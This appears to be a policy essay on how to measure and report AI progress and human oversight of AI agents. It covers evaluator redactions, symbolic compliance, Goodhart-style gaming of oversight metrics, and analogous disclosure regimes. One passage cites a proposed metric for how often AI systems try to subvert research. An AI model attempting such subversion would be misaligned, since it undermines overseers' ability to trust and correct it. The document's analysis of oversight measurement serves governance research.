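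These percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A regulator that tracked only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how companies use the computing power that new controls free up.

Even the total would not be enough, since METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated for reasons other than training compute. A regulator would also need regular measurements of how quickly models were improving, including unreleased models.

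The share of resources that goes to safety is also easy to misinterpret. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI R&D computing power to safety work, or about 12% when it counted only AI-driven R&D. A company could raise the first figure from 6% to 11% by doubling the computing power for safety work or by halving it for everything else, but only the second would be a slowdown.

### Who should see the figures

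Publishing some of this information would help competitors. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of industry-wide aggregates. They name four candidate metrics: how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert research, how companies distribute computing power across research activities, and the capital share, which is the percentage of the AI R&D budget spent on computing power. A company that spends $8 billion of a $10 billion AI R&D budget on computing power has a capital share of 80%. A rise could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that chips have become more expensive.

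Aggregate figures work badly in an industry with so few companies. If four companies use AI in 10% of their high-stakes decisions and a fifth uses it in 80%, the average is 24%, which hides the company that most needs attention. If a total covers only two companies, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. A government could avoid the first problem by collecting each company's figures privately and publishing only the average.

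In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify because the science is so immature. She says companies and outside investigators should therefore produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, which she calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

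Cotra expects companies to learn from one another's published evidence, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from faster progress. It would let other experts judge the evaluators too, making it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. She accepts that limited staff time and companies' redactions make complete transparency impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code.

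### What embedded evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They were still seeking strict control on October 5, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

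Anthropic disputed that description of its discussions as a whole. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. In September the two were still settling how Faculty would report its findings. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

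The companies fear losing trade secrets, and the information they most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Evaluators had no agreed standards or legislation to rely on, and the White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September did not say how independent reviews should work.

Evaluators can face pressures other than formal editorial control. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, stood by their findings and said nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from OpenAI's redactions. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection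 from retaliation.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic was an early test of a compromise between publication and confidential reporting. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the report falls short of evidence transparency and that the public must rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

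Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as commercially necessary and said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is harder to dismiss, because publication could worsen the danger that the report describes. But it applies much less to a figure such as the share of actions that a monitor checks than to details of research methods.

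The public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August risk report offer evidence for both sides. The company expressed more doubt in private than in public, as supporters of confidential reporting would expect. But METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, and readers learned this only because METR, an outsider, had seen both versions and could publish its conclusion.

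Published figures also get misread. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward safety monitoring, but the figures covered safety work in general and only the computing power used for AI R&D. Officials who received the figures confidentially could make the same mistake, and fewer people would be able to correct them.

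Publication doesn't make figures comparable, either. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale of automation, while OpenAI used its classification of research tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. Naam complains that Anthropic releases less detailed data than OpenAI. A government form with fixed definitions would make the companies' figures comparable whether or not they were published.

The better arrangement is to publish the headline figures, their definitions and error rates, and evaluators' conclusions, while keeping research methods confidential. The public would still have to trust an evaluator whenever the important evidence is secret. According to thezvi, Congress should ask to see METR's full report and subpoena Anthropic for it if necessary. Lawmakers could then check METR's reasoning without giving rivals the details, as long as they had advisers who could understand the report.

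## Symbolic compliance and gaming of the figures

A company that expects regulators, insurers or journalists to use its figures against it has a reason to make them look good, whether it publishes them or submits them in confidence. It can describe oversight that barely exists, which is symbolic compliance. Or it can change how its agents work, but only in ways that improve the figures, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

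### Empty reporting and distorted conduct

Research on US civil rights law explains how symbolic compliance arises. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but didn't clearly define discrimination. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarizes a 1992 article in which the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers therefore had to interpret the term themselves, and measured their own compliance. In her account, employers had the most freedom when a law was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. They responded by creating visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures.

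By the time Edelman published *Working Law* (2016), nearly all US companies had antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remained underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tended to earn less. Edelman attributes this partly to managers, who decide what a broad law means in daily practice. Inequality might have been worse without the policies, so its persistence doesn't prove that they did nothing.

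Courts made the problem worse. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that organizations, and later judges, came to treat policies and grievance procedures as symbols of compliance. A regulator of AI agents would make the same mistake as the judges if it assumed that somebody was supervising an agent merely because it had an approval screen.

Other scholars accept the theory but doubt that the result is always bad. Stryker (2019), in *Political Economy and Working Law*, argues that managers don't always cause harm when they reshape legal duties into management routines. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises the question of when symbolic structures might work. An approval screen that staff ignore today could become useful if a new manager gave them time to read it.

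Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People judged by a number find ways to raise it, some of them unrelated to what the number was supposed to track.

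Comparing reports with accurate logs can distinguish symbolic compliance from gaming. If a bank reports that staff review every large transfer and its logs show no reviews, its compliance is symbolic. If the bank games the figure by splitting large transfers into small ones below the reporting threshold, its report will match its logs but still mislead. When staff press an approval button without reading, both problems are present, because no real supervision takes place but the log accurately records the clicks. Both problems differ from a classifier's unintentional labeling mistakes, which can make a figure too high or too low.

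### One approval and 500 tool calls

The choice of what to count can affect a figure more than any change in conduct. Suppose a clerk starts an agent on 500 supplier payments, examines and approves the first, and lets the agent make the other 499 alone. Human involvement is 100% if counted per session, because a person took part in the session, but 1 in 500, or 0.2%, if counted per tool call. Both figures are accurate, but a firm that advertised the 100% as proof of supervision would be complying symbolically.

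The table shows what happens to each count when the firm changes its procedure. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the firm does | Sessions with a person involved | Tool calls with an approval | Payments that a person examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves the first of 500 payments | 100% | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 1 |
| The agent sends payments in batches of 50, and the clerk approves the first batch after looking at one payment | 100% | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 |
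| The agent sends all the payments in one file, and the clerk approves it after looking at one | 100% | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 |
| The agent also asks permission to open each invoice, and the clerk clicks yes every time | 100% | 501 of 1,000 (50.1%) | 1 |
| The clerk examines the 25 largest payments | 100% | 25 of 500 (5%) | 25 |

Session counts can't distinguish any of these procedures. Tool-call counts can, but they rank them badly, since the firm that checks the most payments has the second-lowest share. A firm under pressure to raise its share would do better to batch its payments than to check more of them.

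Firms often have good technical reasons for batching, so a rising share does not necessarily mean that anyone is cheating. This is part of why the gaming that Goodhart's law describes is hard to police. An official who saw the share rise from 0.2% to 100% could not tell from the figure alone whether the firm had redesigned its software to save money, to satisfy the official, or both.

### California's disengagement reports

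Regulators have already tried to judge the safety of autonomous machines by counting how often people intervene. California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each disengagement. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered deactivations of autonomous mode when the company detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required it. The companies' annual reports also gave the miles driven, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement.

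News outlets ranked the companies by miles per disengagement each year. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu had about 18,000 miles per disengagement, up from about 206 the year before. That put it ahead of Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, which had 13,200. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles and had 6 disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million and had 110. With so few events, Baidu's underlying figure could have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, so the ranking was almost no help in judging which car was better.

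The companies also had to decide for themselves which interventions counted. Apple's report for 2018 showed about one disengagement every 1.1 miles. Apple added that it had been counting "important" disengagements separately since July, and these occurred about once every 2,000 miles. The narrower definition improved the figure about 1,800-fold for the same cars. Apple disclosed both numbers, but a rival could have applied the narrower definition from the start and looked far safer.

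A company could also improve its number by testing on empty suburban roads instead of in city centers, or by encouraging its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. In early 2020, Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, published an essay calling it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Cruise had an interest in the argument, although its own figure of about 12,200 miles per disengagement was among the best.

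California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) eventually agreed with the critics. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped disengagement reports because they gave no "meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's own wording is narrower. Given this discrepancy, companies were unlikely to have all counted disengagements the same way.

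California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists monthly and quarterly reports under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. The reports cover miles traveled, braking events, system failures and vehicle immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck. The DMV also proposed reports of police notices for traffic violations. A system failure counts only if a malfunction stops the car from reliably doing its part of the driving and the test driver takes over in response. Stakeholders had asked for this measure because they thought reporting routine deactivations was a burden.

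Companies still decide whether a malfunction was serious enough to count as a failure, so they keep some of their old discretion over the new failure count. They have much less discretion over braking events, which are defined by a measured drop in speed. Gaming one measure can also worsen another. A company could reduce failures by programming its cars to stop in any uncertain situation, but its count of immobilizations would then rise.

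The old reports also covered only testing, so a company that moved its best cars into commercial service removed those cars from the figures. A bill in the California Legislature would have required reports of collisions and disengagements during both testing and commercial service from July 2025. The new rules partly close this gap, because the department's proposed reports of immobilizations and system failures cover both phases.

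### New York's question about automation

New York tried to measure the effect of AI on jobs through the notice that employers must file with the state before mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. According to the National Law Review, an employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

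No employer ticked the automation checkbox on New York's layoff notices in its first year. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counts more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 employees. A state spokesperson confirmed the result in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026), which reports that the employers included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, both of which use AI in their operations.

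Labor and policy experts quoted by Bloomberg Law see the zero as evidence that self-reported notices are a poor way to trace the effect of AI. Arvind Narayanan, posting as random walker, instead takes it as evidence that companies "AI-wash" their layoffs, blaming AI in public for cuts that have other causes. On his reading, companies are more honest on the legal form than in their public statements about AI.

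National figures give a rough estimate of how many New York employers should have ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. But New York's first year fell mostly in 2025, when the count at the same point was 54,694, about 5% of all cuts. At that rate, AI would have contributed to about 1,300 of New York's 28,300 job losses. If those losses were spread evenly, about eight of the 162 employers should have ticked the box, and a zero would be very surprising. A zero would not be surprising if most of the losses came from one or two technology companies based elsewhere.

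A New York Fed survey, which is a more independent check, found that businesses in New York and northern New Jersey were using AI notably more, but that very few had laid anyone off because of it. Some firms were hiring fewer people because of AI, which layoff notices don't cover. So New York's zero may be only slightly too low as an answer to the form's question, but badly misleading about AI's effect on jobs.

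Employers also had some excuse for leaving the box empty. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says that without clear guidance on what counts and whether the answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company that used AI to draft reports and then cut its analysts could argue in good faith for checking the box or for leaving it empty.

New York's legislature responded in June by passing the broader annual reporting bill, while California chose to require more detail. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) describes a law, signed on September 30, that covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation. Employers must state how many jobs are affected and where, which functions they will automate, and what type of technology is responsible. They must also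 put a technology-displacement statement at the top of the notice. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review, though Giella gives July.

The extra detail will make any admissions more useful, but requiring it also discourages employers from making them. An employer that decides AI was a substantial cause must publicly identify the jobs it is automating, while one that decides it was not has nothing further to fill in. The word "substantial" leaves that decision largely to the employer, which is the kind of ambiguity Edelman described. A form that asked every employer to explain its answer, yes or no, would remove this incentive to answer no.

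### When disclosure changes conduct

Disclosure can still work, and supporters often point to restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade from their health inspection. Economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

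Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the health result in 2019 with more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses, and found that the evidence did not support it. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Neighboring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Ho had earlier found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which gave diners little basis for comparing restaurants. An agent statistic on which every vendor scored 99% would have the same problem.

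The usual example from industry is the Toxics Release Inventory, which has required US factories since the late 1980s to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, although the law that created the inventory didn't require any reduction. James Hamilton found that the first publication of the data, in 1989, reduced the stock market value of the companies involved by an average of about $4 million that day, which gave managers a reason to act.

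Part of the fall came from changes in reporting rather than lower releases. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can cut the reported total even if the plant changes nothing. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the readings didn't show the large drops that factories reported. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories falling below the size threshold for reporting. Even so, the evidence for some real improvement is stronger here than for hygiene grades, because investors reacted and most of the decline remains after Bennear's correction.

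Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain in *Full Disclosure* (2007) why some disclosure schemes work better than others. Users must receive the information when they make a decision and in a form that fits their routine. Their choices must then change, and the disclosing company must notice the change and have the ability and incentive to respond. A grade in a restaurant window easily meets the first condition because diners see it at the door.

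A firm buying software to pay its invoices can't use a national average of human involvement to choose between vendors. A figure for each product, such as the share of planted errors that its review process catches, could influence that purchase, and the vendor would notice lost sales. But publishing figures by product also gives each vendor a much stronger incentive to game them than a national average does.

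Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because people don't read it, don't understand it or don't want to make the decision. Lawmakers keep choosing it because it costs the government little and looks like action, and each new disclosure competes for attention with all the others. They mainly criticize disclosures such as mortgage terms and medical consent forms, which are given to ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices. Their objection is weaker for figures that a few specialists at an insurer or regulator would read, but it is a good reason not to expect the public to police AI companies by reading their reports.

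### What AI companies report now

The clearest test of current reporting is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a voluntary scheme that grew out of a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Version 2.0 of its reporting framework includes questions specifically about agents. *Governing agentic AI*, a post by two staff members of the OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs the framework, analyzes the first reports.

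Of 31 reporting organizations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 describe specific practices for identifying agent risks, and 16 explain how their risk management covers agents over a system's lifetime. Eight assess the whole system, including the model and the agent's tools, data, memory and connections. One very small company checks what each AI tool could do without human action.

These figures count organizations that describe a practice, not agent actions, approvals or interruptions. An organization that checks ten risky actions a year adds as much to the total of 20 as one that checks ten million, or one that wrote down a procedure and never used it. Some reports indicate scale, from a handful of internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases, but a product release isn't a unit of activity either.

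The descriptions are still useful, since a regulator who learns that only 8 of 26 organizations assess the whole system knows where to start asking questions. Because the scheme is voluntary, organizations with weak practices may not report, so the true proportion across all companies that use agents is probably lower.

Academic assessments of companies face the same limit. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which researchers designed to judge how well a country could withstand harm from AI. They drew up 16 indicators for companies that deploy agents, covering, for example, how much agents may do without approval, how well a company logs their behavior, and whether it discloses incidents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant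 excerpts by indicator.

The study gives no overall score. The researchers say it measures Microsoft's "disclosed posture", and they can't verify that Microsoft does what it describes. They chose Microsoft partly because its documents are unusually rich, so gaps there would be more telling than gaps at a company that publishes little.

Coverage was strongest where safety measures also help sales, as with identity controls for agents and defensive security products. It was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people its agents harm, and incident disclosure. Microsoft claimed that no "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from an AI malfunction, and the researchers ask how it defined such events. The word "important" in Apple's disengagement report raised the same question.

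The results also show why the number of excerpts shouldn't serve as a score. Risk thresholds had the most keyword matches, 25, yet Microsoft requires further review of models that reach its critical tier rather than prohibiting their release. Error remediation had 15, but Microsoft mostly used the word "remediation" for fixing security flaws, not for compensating victims. Simons and colleagues suggest that future work could grade companies by the percentage of recommended actions their documents cover. Companies that knew about such a grade could raise it by rewriting their documents without changing their practices.

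The researchers also propose testing whether the grades mean anything by checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. That test would need reliable counts of incidents and agent activity, and neither exists yet for most companies.

### Testing the remedies

For the five firms in the invoice table, fixing the unit of count is the most effective single remedy. If the statistic counted payments instead of tool calls, and counted a payment as supervised only when a person approved it individually, the two firms that approve payments in bulk would score 0%, the two whose clerk approves a single payment would score 0.2%, and the firm that examined 25 payments would score 5%. Batching payments or adding trivial permission requests would no longer raise a firm's score.

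The remaining loopholes are smaller. A firm could split one $100,000 payment into ten of $10,000 and approve nine of them quickly, so the office should also publish the share of money that a person approved. Fixed units also work only for activities that have a natural unit, such as a payment, a deleted account or a sent email, and a week of software development has no obvious one.

Paired measures are figures that are hard to improve together. If the clerk has an hour for reviewing, the firm with 501 approvals leaves about 7 seconds for each, while the firm that checks 25 payments leaves 144 seconds. Publishing the number of approvals alongside the time spent on each would expose the trivial permission requests. It would not expose the firm that sends one file, since the clerk could leave the approval window open for the hour. Testers could catch that firm by hiding a false payment among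 the largest 25. A clerk who examined all 25 would have a good chance of finding it, and the other four would have almost none. Staff may learn to recognize such tests, so somebody outside the firm should design them.

A random audit, in which inspectors compare a firm's report with its original logs, works best against false reports. How well it deters them depends on the penalty. The New York reporting bill would fine firms up to $500 a day for not reporting, or $182,500 over a year. If a false report carried the same penalty and saved a firm $50,000 a year in staff time, the state would have to audit more than 27% of firms annually to make lying unprofitable. With a penalty of $1 million, 5% would be enough. Audits do little against Goodhart's law, because the report from the firm with 501 approvals would match its logs. To catch that firm, an auditor would also have to interview the clerk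 or watch the work.

Firms have less reason to game figures collected by a statistical agency if no regulator, customer or plaintiff will see their answers. US law already allows statistical agencies to promise that information supplied for statistics won't be used to regulate or prosecute the company that gave it. The New York Fed's survey, for instance, found reduced hiring that firms had no place to report on the state's form, though the difference in the questions may explain this better than any difference in candor.

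But confidentiality would remove the pressure that Fung, Graham and Weil think makes disclosure work. Diners can't avoid a dirty restaurant that appears only in a county average, and investors can't mark down an anonymous polluter. A regulator also could not use the agency's records to find the firm with the unread approval screen. Governments that want both an accurate national figure and pressure on individual companies would need to collect data for each separately, and keep the statistical office's records away from inspectors.
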